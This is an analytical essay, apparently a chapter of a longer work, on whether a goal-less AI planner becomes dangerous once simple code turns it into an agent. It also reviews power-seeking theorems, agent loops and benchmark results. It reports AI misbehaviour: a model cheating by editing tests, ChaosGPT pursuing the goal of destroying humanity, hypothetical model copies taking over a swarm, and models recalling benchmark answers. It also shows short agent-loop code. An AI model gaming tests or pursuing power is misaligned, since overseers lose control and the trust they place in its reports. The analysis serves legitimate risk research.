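Ngo proposed running only the top line. The middle line is Karnofsky's adviser, and the bottom line is an agent.

Yudkowsky agreed that the proposal made sense and called such a system "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that training would reliably produce a planner concerned only with hypothetical situations. A plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in an imagined situation might also do so in the real one. His main reply was that if someone gives the planner the actual world as its hypothetical situation, it becomes the dangerous system Ngo wanted to avoid, without acquiring any new drive or starting to care about anything.

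Soares pointed out that even then the planner would only be describing plans. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a difference, but said that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away from being a Big Scary Thing". A shell is a program that runs the commands a user types. If a planner writes its plans as commands, this is enough to turn it into an agent:

```
./planner "cheapest delivery" | sh
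```

The vertical bar passes the planner's output to `sh`, the shell, which runs it. This is Tallinn's master program in its shortest form.

Yudkowsky then inferred that the planner is "therefore also liable to be Big and Scary in many ways" before anyone types the line. This doesn't follow for every kind of danger. Changing `print` to `book` in the parcel program is a tiny edit, yet without it the program can't spend any money. The adviser and the agent share whatever is in the plan, so the inference works best when the plan itself is harmful and its readers can't tell. For instance, Yudkowsky asked what difference it would make whether a superintelligence sent DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retyped them into an email. It would make very little difference if the person can't judge the sequences.

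Ngo hoped that training could limit the harmful part of a planner's thinking. The planner might be allowed to give only the outlines of a plan, or learn to spend 99% of its effort on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry it out. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He also said the danger depends on how hard the plan is to find. He could safely write a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but that plan would be useless. He agreed that existing systems could beat people at many tasks without being general enough to try to take over the world. He and Ngo didn't settle how far beyond human ability a planner could go before its advice became too dangerous to use.

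Scott Alexander, who reviewed the dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, understood the one line differently. He imagined asking an infinitely good version of the language model GPT-3 to continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligence did next. To continue the story perfectly, it would need an accurate model of such an agent. Alexander took the one line to be whatever connects its model of the agent to the output.

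In Yudkowsky's version, a person has to write the line of code, which is outside the planner. Alexander thought Yudkowsky feared that training might accidentally add "that line of code" inside the system if behaving like an agent earned more reward. He considered this less bad than many other situations because the AI wouldn't be trying to add the line itself. On Alexander's reading, the worry is about how training might give a system goals, but Yudkowsky's remark also applies to a planner that never acquires any. The "one line" wording goes back at least to the 2021 chat, a decade after Tallinn called his master program trivial.

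### A plan that is itself a program

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 post by a writer who uses the name Veedrac, tells a story about a planner that supplies its own master program. The planner is a language model that has no wants, no memory between uses and only about ten seconds' worth of coherent thought at a time. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it returns a short script. In simplified Python, the script does this:

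```
for idea in ask("List ways to get paperclips"):
    run(ask("Write code for this: " + idea))
```

The script prompts the model for ideas, then for code that implements each idea, and runs the code. To write this script, the model only has to know that programs can call language models and recognise that such a program might be an effective way to get paperclips. It doesn't need to want to become an agent. In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it.

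The post then describes what else could have happened. The script might have crashed, or it might have placed a dozen orders for paperclips. In the worst case, one of the model's many copies notices that nobody is coordinating them. Some copies write better versions of the script, and one branch starts keeping a shared database and eventually shuts down the others. The model is no more intelligent than before, but the programs around it have become an agent that tries to make as many paperclips as possible.

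In this version, nobody sets out to build an agent. Someone still has to run the script, but they may think they are just taking advice. According to *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, which makes dangerous options available, and an agent merely carries them out. The post therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky's emphasis on search. The model it describes was optimised during training and doesn't have to search through possible futures when it answers.

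One reader commented on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* that the post presents an intuition as if it were an argument, and that "agency is orthogonal to optimization power" is clearly false on any reasonable definition of the terms. The first complaint is fair for the second half of the story. Returning the script takes only ordinary knowledge of programming, but the growth of the swarm depends on a long series of repairs, and in the story they simply succeed. Even the script is flawed, because the model has to guess the command for calling itself and guesses wrong. The printed version also misspells a variable, so each request for code would leave out the idea that the code is supposed to implement.

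The post ends with cases that don't require a script. A planner that only gives advice might help its user invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which somebody could use to kill everyone. Or it might help improve computers until someone else can build a dangerous AI. These are reasonable worries about powerful technology, but they would apply equally to a brilliant human engineer, and they have little to do with converting planners into agents.

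### One planner for every goal

Some people who expect planners to become more general compare them with computers. A computer is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation given the right program and enough time and memory. Makers of early video games built a special circuit for each game, but manufacturers now put general-purpose chips in everything from toothbrushes to microwave ovens and change only the software. By analogy, a "goal-complete" AI, a term dating from December 2023, would accept any goal and produce actions that effectively steer the world towards it. Those who make the comparison predict that developers will end up with such systems for the same reason that manufacturers ended up with general-purpose chips.

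If this is right, someone with a master program won't have to look for a planner that happens to handle their goal. But the analogy is loose, because a planner may be excellent at one goal and hopeless at another, while a computer either can or can't run a given program. General-purpose chips also haven't removed the need for separate safeguards. For example, a water heater may have a thermal fuse that cuts the power if the chip controlling its temperature fails.

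In *LLMs as a planning overhang*, the master program is another AI. The post accepts that language models are largely harmless as tools, but predicts that they will become an "accelerant" when AI systems with goals of their own arrive and use them to plan. It suggests that since people will probably build such agents anyway, it might be better to speed up research on agents and slow down research on planners, so that the first agents have weaker planners to use. If agents are the dangerous part, this proposal makes sense only if they are unavoidable and an early agent would do much less harm without a good planner.

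### Drive

Yudkowsky and Soares gave a different answer in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a 2025 page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train an AI to be effective rather than design its behaviour line by line, and that as it becomes more effective it tends to become more driven and behave more like an agent. One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by changing the tests. They also point out, much as Gwern does, that companies are trying to build agents because customers and investors want them.

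This answer puts the danger largely inside the planner, without relying on a master program. In the 2021 chat, by contrast, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a planner with no drive at all, and Yudkowsky said that "the structure of planning" made it dangerous. He could be right both times. But if researchers managed to train a planner that never acted on its own initiative, the 2025 argument about drive wouldn't apply to it, though a user could still connect it to a shell.

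### Four different claims

The versions since 2012 rely on four claims, and the 2021 chat and the 2025 page each combine two of them. Only the claim that conversion is easy matches Tallinn's argument about the master program.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Selling millions of agents would show that people want them, but not that a few lines of code can turn any good planner into an effective agent. A model that cheats on a test may have some drive of its own, but that wouldn't show how dangerous a planner without any drive would be. Easily converting a harmless adviser into a harmful agent wouldn't show that the adviser's search was dangerous or that training had given it goals.

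| Claim | Versions that use it | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion is cheap | Tallinn's emails; Ngo and Yudkowsky; *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*; *LLMs as a planning overhang* | How much code and access people need to make a good planner act, and how well the resulting agent works |
| The search for plans is itself hazardous | Bostrom; Ngo and Yudkowsky | Whether planners with harmless goals return harmful plans, or cause harm while searching |
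| Competition pulls tools into agency | Gwern; *Aren’t AIs just tools?* | Whether owners who remove the human check outperform those who keep it |
| Training for competence produces drive | Astral Codex Ten; *Aren’t AIs just tools?* | Whether more capable systems more often pursue goals that nobody gave them |

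## Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

Tallinn never wrote his argument out as a list of premises. Most of the pieces are in Karnofsky and Tallinn, though, and with the gaps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. The planner accepts almost any goal.
2. Its plans would mostly work if someone carried them out.
3. Converting the planner into an agent is cheap.
4. Someone will convert it, on purpose or by accident.
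5. Competent pursuit of some of the goals that people are likely to supply would be catastrophic.
6. So the planner is dangerous, even if it has no goals of its own.

Steps 1 and 2 describe the oracle that Tallinn assumed. Step 3 comes from his word "trivial", and step 4 from his remark that someone might connect a master program knowingly or because of a bug. His oxygen program illustrates only half of step 5, because it shows that a goal could be catastrophic but not whether anyone is likely to supply such a goal.

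An engineer could test the first three steps on a particular planner without knowing much about its future users. Step 4 is a prediction about how people will behave. Step 5 is partly a claim about the effects of pursuing a goal and partly a prediction about which goals people are likely to supply.

On 15 May 2011, Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He was denying step 3 with "neither easy" and step 4 with "nor tempting". Driverless taxis now plan and follow their own routes, after many years of expensive engineering, so he was right that it wasn't easy but wrong that it wouldn't tempt anyone.

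*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a better-known argument for AI risk, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, but that agents with acceptable goals will be much harder to build than agents with bad goals that still look attractive to use. He then argues that some of the bad ones will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all control, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe. His argument depends on the goals of the systems themselves, whereas Tallinn's argument about planners depends on the goals of their users. A reader who expects researchers to solve the problem of giving AI systems good goals could therefore reject Carlsmith's argument and still accept Tallinn's.

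### A gap between the steps

As written, the first five steps could be true of a planner that never does any serious harm. Suppose people give it 1,000 goals, and ten of them would be catastrophic if an agent pursued them competently. The planner might succeed at the other 990 and fail at those ten. It would still accept almost any goal, and most of its plans would still work.

This is plausible, because catastrophic goals are probably harder to achieve than the average goal, and a planner that learned by trial and error has had no practice at removing the oxygen from an atmosphere. Step 4 has the same weakness. It is true if someone converts the planner so that it can book couriers, but that case doesn't lead to step 5.

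Closing the gap requires a single case in which someone supplies a catastrophic goal, the planner is good at that particular goal, and the code around it can carry out that particular plan. Tallinn partly closed the gap on 21 June, when he and Karnofsky agreed to discuss a system that beats the best human teams at every intellectual task, since such a planner wouldn't be weak at any of the ten goals. If the planner is less capable than that, someone has to test its competence at the harmful goals separately, because a high average score on ordinary tasks doesn't establish it.

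### Are any likely goals catastrophic?

If someone asks a planner to end the oxygen supply and the plan works, the catastrophe follows from the goal, and the only uncertainty is how many people would ask for this. If the goal is innocent but badly specified, the catastrophe has to come from the way the planner pursues it.

Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because this is the fastest way to run the trials.

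Thorstad thinks such examples assume that people will have to state their goals as crude formulas. He argues that language models understand what people mean and are therefore much less prone to exploit careless wording. He asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons.

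This is decent evidence that the model can recognize what people would object to, but weaker evidence about planning, because Thorstad named the horrible step himself and the model only had to reject it. A planner comparing thousands of possible research programmes would have to identify the horrible steps unprompted, including some that look unremarkable when described. Even so, Thorstad's point makes step 5 less plausible for innocent requests than it seemed in 2011, when Karnofsky and Tallinn had no program that could interpret a request the way a person would.

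It does less about malicious requests. A planner could refuse those too, but one that refuses harmful goals no matter who asks doesn't satisfy step 1. It also has a concern that persists across tasks, which is an owned goal. If this concern is what keeps users safe, then the planner is safer because it has a goal of its own.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Step 6 can easily be read in two ways. The weak conclusion is that a planner is not safe just because it has no goals of its own. The strong conclusion is that having its own goals makes no difference to how dangerous a planner is.

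The premises support only the weak conclusion, that a planner without goals of its own could cause a catastrophe. Steps 1 to 5 describe how this could happen, but they don't compare such a planner with one that has its own goals, so they can't show that the two are equally dangerous. Similarly, a house with no gas supply can still burn down, but that doesn't show that a gas leak makes no difference to the risk of fire.

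Karnofsky and Tallinn both accepted the weak conclusion within a week of their phone call. On 17 May Tallinn wrote that they roughly agreed the Google Maps AGI was not safe, because the risk of misuse, through a bug or malice, was too high.

Karnofsky's reply the next day gives a reason to doubt the strong conclusion. He thought the system would be safe if its user had good intentions, particularly if the user was willing to let other people impose checks and balances. If he was right, it matters a great deal whether the goals belong to the system or to its user, because a user's good intentions are no protection against a system with a hostile goal of its own.

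*Tools versus agents* compares Karnofsky's tool and agent, which begin with the same calculation. This similarity can't settle anything about a system having goals of its own, because neither definition specifies whether the goal persists into the next task. A reader may still easily move from the weak conclusion to the strong one by inferring that the danger lies in the shared calculation and that everything else is detail.

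One contributor to *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* argued that a failure in a very advanced AI meant as a tool is "mostly indistinguishable" from a failure in one meant as an agent, because the underlying mathematics has gone wrong in both cases, whatever the system is called. The contributor would not completely deny that tools might be safer. The argument is also about systems whose mathematics is wrong, whereas Tallinn's master program works with a planner that does exactly what its designers wanted.

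### Multiplying the steps

A rough model shows how the steps combine. Let *N* be the number of requests that a planner receives in some period, *q* the share of requests with a harmful goal, *e* the share of the resulting plans that someone or something runs, and *c* the chance that a plan succeeds once it is running. Then:

```
expected harmful successes = N × q × e × c
```

Some invented figures show how the probabilities combine. Suppose one in 100,000 of a million requests has a harmful goal, which makes ten harmful requests. If one plan in ten runs, there is one attempt, and if an attempt has an even chance of working, the expected number of harmful successes is 0.5. If the requests are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 39%.

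Halving any of the four factors halves the danger, and reducing any of them to zero removes it, so the danger doesn't lie in any single factor. It is zero when nobody misuses an excellent planner, or when many malicious people use a planner whose plans never work.

The three usual replies to Tallinn each concern mainly a different factor. Access control limits who may give the planner a goal, which lowers *q* by keeping out people with harmful goals. Defaults lower *e*, because a plan on a screen has no effect until somebody carries it out. Obstacles in the world, such as locked doors, scarce materials and other people's resistance, lower *c*.

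However, changing one factor can change another. Suppose that nine of the ten people with harmful goals are idly curious and would never carry out a plan, while the tenth certainly would. A check that deters the nine curious people reduces *q* by 90% but raises *e* from 0.1 to 1, so the expected number of successes doesn't change.

| Case | Harmful requests | Plans run | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
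| Starting figures | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nine in ten harmful requests turned away at random | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Only the nine idle ones turned away | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The product runs every plan automatically | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The second and third rows would look identical in a report on how many harmful requests a company had blocked.

For a similar reason, *c* has to be the success rate of harmful plans that somebody runs. If a planner succeeds at 90% of ordinary tasks but only 1% of harmful ones, *c* is 0.01, and the starting result falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

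Requests that are accidentally harmful also belong in *q*. They may be harder to deal with than malicious ones, because checking the user's intentions will reveal nothing wrong, and a person who doesn't suspect any harm has less reason to hesitate before carrying out the plan.

The model also gives every success the same weight, whether it is a stolen password or the end of the oxygen supply. Catastrophes would need separate and presumably much smaller values of *q* and *c*, which we can't estimate from a long record of minor misuse.

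Tallinn's complaint about too many "ands" also applies to his own argument. If each of the five premises is 80% likely to be true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The weak conclusion is at least that likely, because a planner might be dangerous for some other reason, such as the side effects of its search.

In the starting example, any one request has only a one in two million chance of ending in a harmful success, because several unlikely things must all happen. But across a million requests, the chance of at least one harmful success is much higher.

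How much this matters depends on where the uncertainty comes from. The 0.5 for *c* could mean that half of the harmful plans work, in which case a hundred times as many requests would make a harmful success almost certain. It could also mean that there is an even chance that the planner is good enough for all of them to work and an even chance that none do. In that case, the probability of a harmful success can't rise above 50%, however many requests there are, because every attempt fails if the planner isn't good enough.

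All of this concerns goals supplied to the planner. A planner with a harmful goal of its own could also do damage that doesn't begin with any of the *N* requests.

### Can behaviour show whose goal it is?

The weak conclusion is about planners that have no goals of their own, so it assumes that we can tell which planners those are. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that we can't infer an irrational agent's goals just by choosing the simplest explanation of its behavior, which makes these planners harder to identify.

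They wanted to know whether a machine could work out what people value by watching what they do. Their model has three parts. A reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation. A policy π says which action the person takes in each situation. A planner *p* connects them, by turning a reward function into a policy:

```
p(R) = π
```

As in the parcel program, the planner and the goal are separate, and the planner takes the goal as an input. An observer sees only π and must infer *p* and *R* from it.

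Suppose a parcel program always chooses the bicycle, and we can't see its code. At least four explanations fit.

| What the planner does | What earns reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the most reward | A low price | Bicycle |
| Picks the least reward | A high price | Bicycle |
| Picks the most reward | Choosing the bicycle, and nothing else | Bicycle |
| Picks the bicycle regardless | Nothing | Bicycle |

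Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this always happens. Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward, as in the last row. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

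An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. But once we have the behaviour, it takes only a few more lines to write "do this regardless, and reward nothing", so the silly explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. The explanation in the second row is about as short as the one in the first, because it only reverses the planner and the reward. They also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a real person would be longer than the silly ones, because it would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

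They conclude that behaviour alone isn't enough to judge someone's goals, and that an observer has to add assumptions about what people value or how they reason. People do this all the time, and often agree with one another, so the result doesn't show that judging goals is hopeless.

For planners, the theorem bears on the phrase "without goals of its own". Suppose a system faithfully does whatever each prompt asks. We can describe it as a planner that has only supplied goals, or as an agent with one goal of its own, which is to do what the latest prompt asks. If the two descriptions imply the same behaviour in every possible situation, no behavioural experiment can distinguish them.

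Two systems that behave identically everywhere are equally dangerous, whatever we call their goals. This doesn't establish the strong conclusion, because the cases that worry people involve differences in behaviour. A dispatch program that favours the firm's vans when nobody has asked it to behaves differently from one that doesn't, at least on some orders. But testers see a limited number of orders, and both programs may return the same option on all of them.

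The theorem also concerns only behaviour. Nobody can read a language model the way they can read the parcel planner's code, but its developers know something about how they trained it, and that knowledge may be a reasonable basis for the extra assumptions.

### Counting goals

In step 5, a goal that sounds harmless may still lead to a plan for gathering power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect plans that at least keep options open. A decision-maker is retargetable, roughly, if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

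Their simplest example comes from the video game *Pac-Man*. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can have a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal assigns 10 points to one of these three outcomes, 5 to another and 0 to the last. There are six such goals. Being killed is the best outcome for two of them and a piece of fruit is best for the other four, so going right is best for four of the six goals.

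Adding a pear on the right makes four possible outcomes, which can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Each outcome comes first in six of these rankings, so going left is best in 6 and going right is best in 18. The result would be the same if the outcomes weren't fruit, because it depends only on going left leading to one outcome and going right keeping three within reach.

The general theorem starts with any goal for which the decision-maker goes left. Swapping the ghost's points with those of the cherry, the apple or the pear gives three new goals for which it goes right. If different starting goals never lead to the same new goal, it goes right for at least three times as many goals as it goes left. With *n* such swaps, the ratio is at least *n* to 1.

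The theorem doesn't require a perfect decision-maker, and it covers some that learn by trial and error. It doesn't cover a "stubborn" one that goes left whatever its goal, because no swap can redirect it.

The theorem describes planners that accept almost any goal and can reach it, and both conditions matter. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so changing its reward can't send it to treasure elsewhere. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be far more retargetable, and they suspect that retargetability is part of what makes an algorithm impressive. If so, steps 1 and 2 tend to become true together, and plans that keep options open become more common as planners improve, whether or not the planners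 have goals of their own.

But 18 out of 24 is a proportion of possible rankings, and people do not give agents goals at random. Suppose the single outcome on the left is "book the courier, then switch off", and the three on the right all require the agent to stay on. Three quarters of the rankings favour staying on, but if 99 out of 100 customers only want a courier, 99% of requests favour switching off. Requests could also favour staying on more often than the rankings do, because many people want money or influence and will ask for them directly.

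The count also depends on what the goals rank. If someone lumps the cherry, the apple and the pear together as "fruit", there are two outcomes and two rankings, and the advantage of going right disappears. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a situation in *Montezuma's Revenge* in which four of the game's five moves lead to death. Most goals that rank the moves themselves favour one of the four deadly moves, while most goals that rank what the player eventually reaches favour staying alive. They regard a system that is retargetable only over its moves as less worrying, though also less useful.

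The paper explicitly states that its theorem doesn't prove anyone will build AI agents that seek power over the world. One exception it gives is an AI aligned with human interests, such as a map-making robot that keeps itself running because people want it to.

An AI might also resist being shut down without trying to take over. Thorstad points out that agents might seek some power without seeking enough to permanently disempower humanity, and he argues that Turner and his colleagues' theorems don't show that agents would seek that much. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

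That comparison is less reassuring about a bare planner than about a person. The function `cheapest` scores plans only by price, so if robbing a bank scored best, `plan` would return it. Thorstad's point about degree holds up better. Delivering a parcel takes a few pounds and a courier account, and a plan that included conquering the city first would be slower, more expensive and more likely to fail.

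*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* partly defends instrumental convergence against such doubts, arguing that it predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Few requests to a planner offer such a chance. A request to win a war or seize control of a government might, but the person making it already wants power, so the planner doesn't have to discover on its own that power would be useful.

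## How much code turns a planner into an agent, and does the agent work?

When Tallinn called his master program trivial in 2011, nobody had a general planner to attach it to. Language models now make it possible to test his claim, which is step 3 of the argument. The code that turns one into an agent can be as short as this:

```
history = [goal]

while True:
    action = model(history)
    if action == "done":
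        break
    result = run(action)
    history += [action, result]
```

Here `model` sends text to the language model and returns its reply, and `run` passes that reply to a shell. Suppose the goal is to find out why a courier firm's website shows some deliveries at £0. The model might first write a command to search the firm's code for "price". The loop runs the command and adds it and the matching lines to the history. The model then reads the history and writes a command to open one of the files. It continues until it has changed the code, run the tests and written "done".

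The model keeps nothing between calls, so the loop must resend the whole history each time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word), the hundredth call contains 100,000 tokens, and the model reads about five million over all hundred calls.

### From ReAct to ChaosGPT

This design is often called a ReAct loop, after *ReAct* (2022), which had language models alternate between writing out their reasoning and taking an action, such as searching Wikipedia. On a set of questions that required several articles and a set of factual claims to check, this worked better than having the model only take actions. It did about as well as having the model reason in writing without looking anything up, and combining the two methods worked best.

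It was less clear that the loop had made the model a better planner. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the model's success in AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, to the worked examples in the prompt. Even replacing some words in the examples with synonyms could affect the results. The model did well when the examples closely resembled the task, so some of its apparent planning had come from the person who wrote them.

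By then many people had built agents of this kind. In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT, which took a few goals from a user and had OpenAI's GPT-4 pursue them with access to web searches and files. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was simpler. It kept a to-do list, prompted the model to do the first item, then prompted it to add new items and put the list in order. The first version had fewer than 200 lines of code.

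In April an anonymous user gave AutoGPT a list of goals that included destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. It searched for information about the most powerful nuclear bombs, tried to recruit another AI agent and posted on Twitter, but it accomplished nothing else.

Agents like these were easy to build, but they mostly failed at long tasks. They repeated searches, lost track of their goals and kept adding to their plans. One reason was that the history of their steps soon became too long for the model to read. The standard version of GPT-4 could only take in about 8,000 tokens, so at 1,000 tokens a step it would run out of room after eight steps. The program then had to summarise the earlier steps or store them elsewhere, and the model might never see an important detail again.

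ChaosGPT closely resembles Tallinn's oxygen program. Within weeks of AutoGPT's release, someone had turned a planner into an agent and given it a catastrophic goal. ChaosGPT lacked step 2, a planner whose plans would mostly work. GPT-4 could write a plausible list of steps for starting a business or taking over the world, but that is a poor test of planning competence, because a list can look good without working.

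### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has the same chance of getting each step right, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing is then its chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

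If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing every step falls to half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it falls to half after 693, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks ten times as long. Someone who asks a chatbot for one step at a time might barely notice the improvement, but an agent could go from failing at most of its long tasks to finishing most of them.

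This calculation assumes that agents can't fix their mistakes. In practice, a model that mistypes a command usually gets an error message on the next pass and can try again. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right corrects nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it corrects half of them, the chance is 61%.

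But agents don't always repair the errors they notice, and some errors can't be undone. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, saw both problems with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. In one run, the model made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good and submitted it anyway. Another task allowed a limited number of queries to a function. In several runs, the model ran an automated script that used up most of them without printing the results.

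### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR times skilled people attempting most of its tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

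When METR (2026) re-measured 14 models with a larger set of tasks, GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes. Running a business was therefore far beyond what AutoGPT could do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks newer results. In August 2026 the latest addition was still an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from May, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long as GPT-4's.

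METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the true figure for Mythos Preview might be much higher. A time horizon describes how difficult a task is for people, and agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier work, and METR expects time horizons for different kinds of useful work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The human times come from people new to the task, so an employee who already knows the code might need much less than 16 hours.

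METR's results also show that accumulated slips can't fully explain failure. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, it would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. Some tasks seem to contain a step that the model can't do however often it tries, while others are well within its ability.

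The loop changed much less than the time horizons did, so most of the improvement must have come from the models. METR has taken most of its measurements with two scaffolds. One, named after ReAct, is about as simple as the loop above. The other, Triframe, has copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, and then runs only the highest-rated one.

### An agent in 100 lines

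The team behind SWE-agent, a 2024 program that used a language model to fix software, later built a much simpler version called mini-SWE-agent. Its only tool is a shell, and it appends everything that happens to a single list. The developers say the agent itself is about 100 lines of Python, with "a bit more" for the parts that connect to the model, run the commands and start the program. The maintainers of SWE-bench, the test it was built for, describe it as "just a simple ReAct agent loop".

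Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the code at about 9,000 lines. The developers count only the central part, while his figure presumably covers the whole package, which also includes a viewer for past runs and support for several kinds of isolated environment. Neither figure includes the language model or the operating system. `run` can be a single line because programmers have spent decades making computers carry out typed commands.

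SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the agent's changes work. Mini-SWE-agent can solve more than 74% of the problems, according to its developers.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives results for 84 models, all run in mini-SWE-agent. The weakest, Command A, solved 7.8% of the problems, GPT-5 solved 69% and Claude Opus 5 solved 97%. This is strong evidence that turning a planner into an agent takes little code once the model is good enough, at least for work that can be done through a shell. It is equally strong evidence that the loop provides very little of the agent's competence, because scores varied this widely among models running in the same program.

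### Can we trust the scores?

The highest scores probably exaggerate what the models can do. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems they examined, which OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. For example, some tests require a function name that the problem description never mentions, so they reject correct solutions that use a different name.

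That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, even for a perfect programmer. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. To reach 97%, Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

A model might pass a hidden test by guessing what it requires or by remembering the answer. OpenAI tested models from three companies and found that all of them could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. While working on one problem, GPT-5.2 recalled a software project's release notes, which named a parameter that the hidden tests required. An agent can't rely on such memory to solve a new problem.

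Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. DeepSWE, a newer test, avoids most of the memory problem because its developers wrote the tasks from scratch. According to Epoch AI, all the models on the DeepSWE leaderboard run in mini-SWE-agent. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 had scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.7 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 66.6% of the older problems in the Vals AI tests, scored zero.

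The 100-line program can therefore solve some difficult problems that are new to every model. But Haiku's results show that performance on familiar work is not a reliable way to judge a planner.

### Plain loops and commercial scaffolds

METR tested whether professionally built scaffolds get much more out of good models than the short loop does, and found no statistically significant difference. It compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. Claude Code and Codex are the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. To find out how much the results depended on chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its data and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly the 50% expected if there were no difference, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

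METR also checked whether the token limit had held Claude Code back. Raising the limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

This comparison calls for caution because customers normally use the commercial products interactively, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though no user was present. METR also thought that small changes to the prompts might have improved the commercial scaffolds moderately. Codex is a fairly simple loop and Triframe is more complicated, so the GPT-5 comparison isn't really between a plain loop and an elaborate commercial product.

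The differences were larger in other tests. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared Codex with Terminus 2, a scaffold that only lets the model type commands. Its results appear below with those from Vals AI, which used mini-SWE-agent as the plain loop.

| Test | Model | Plain loop | Commercial scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 85.8% (Claude Code) |
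| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 76.4% (Codex) |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% (Codex) |
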